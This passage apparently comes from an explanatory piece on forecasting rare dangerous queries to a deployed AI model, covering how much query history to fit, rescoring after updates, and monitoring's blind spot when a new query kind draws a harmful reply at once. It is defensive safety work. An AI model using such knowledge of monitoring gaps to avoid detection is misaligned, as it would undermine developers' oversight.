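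The developer must also decide how much of the query history to include in the fit. Suppose they have scored a million queries when a dangerous new kind begins to make up one query in 1,000. The next 10,000 scored queries will include about ten of the new kind. A fit to the whole history treats them as the top ten in a million, which makes them look about 100 times rarer than they now are. A fit to the latest 10,000 gets their frequency about right, but must extrapolate further because it uses fewer queries. After a model update, the developer can rescore stored queries if the company's privacy rules allow it to keep them.

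When a new kind of query gets a harmful reply immediately, monitoring gives no warning, and that reply may be the first sign of the problem. Schwarzer and Niekum's training could make later forecasts more accurate, but nobody has tested the training and forecasting together, and the combination would still need examples of the new kind of query.
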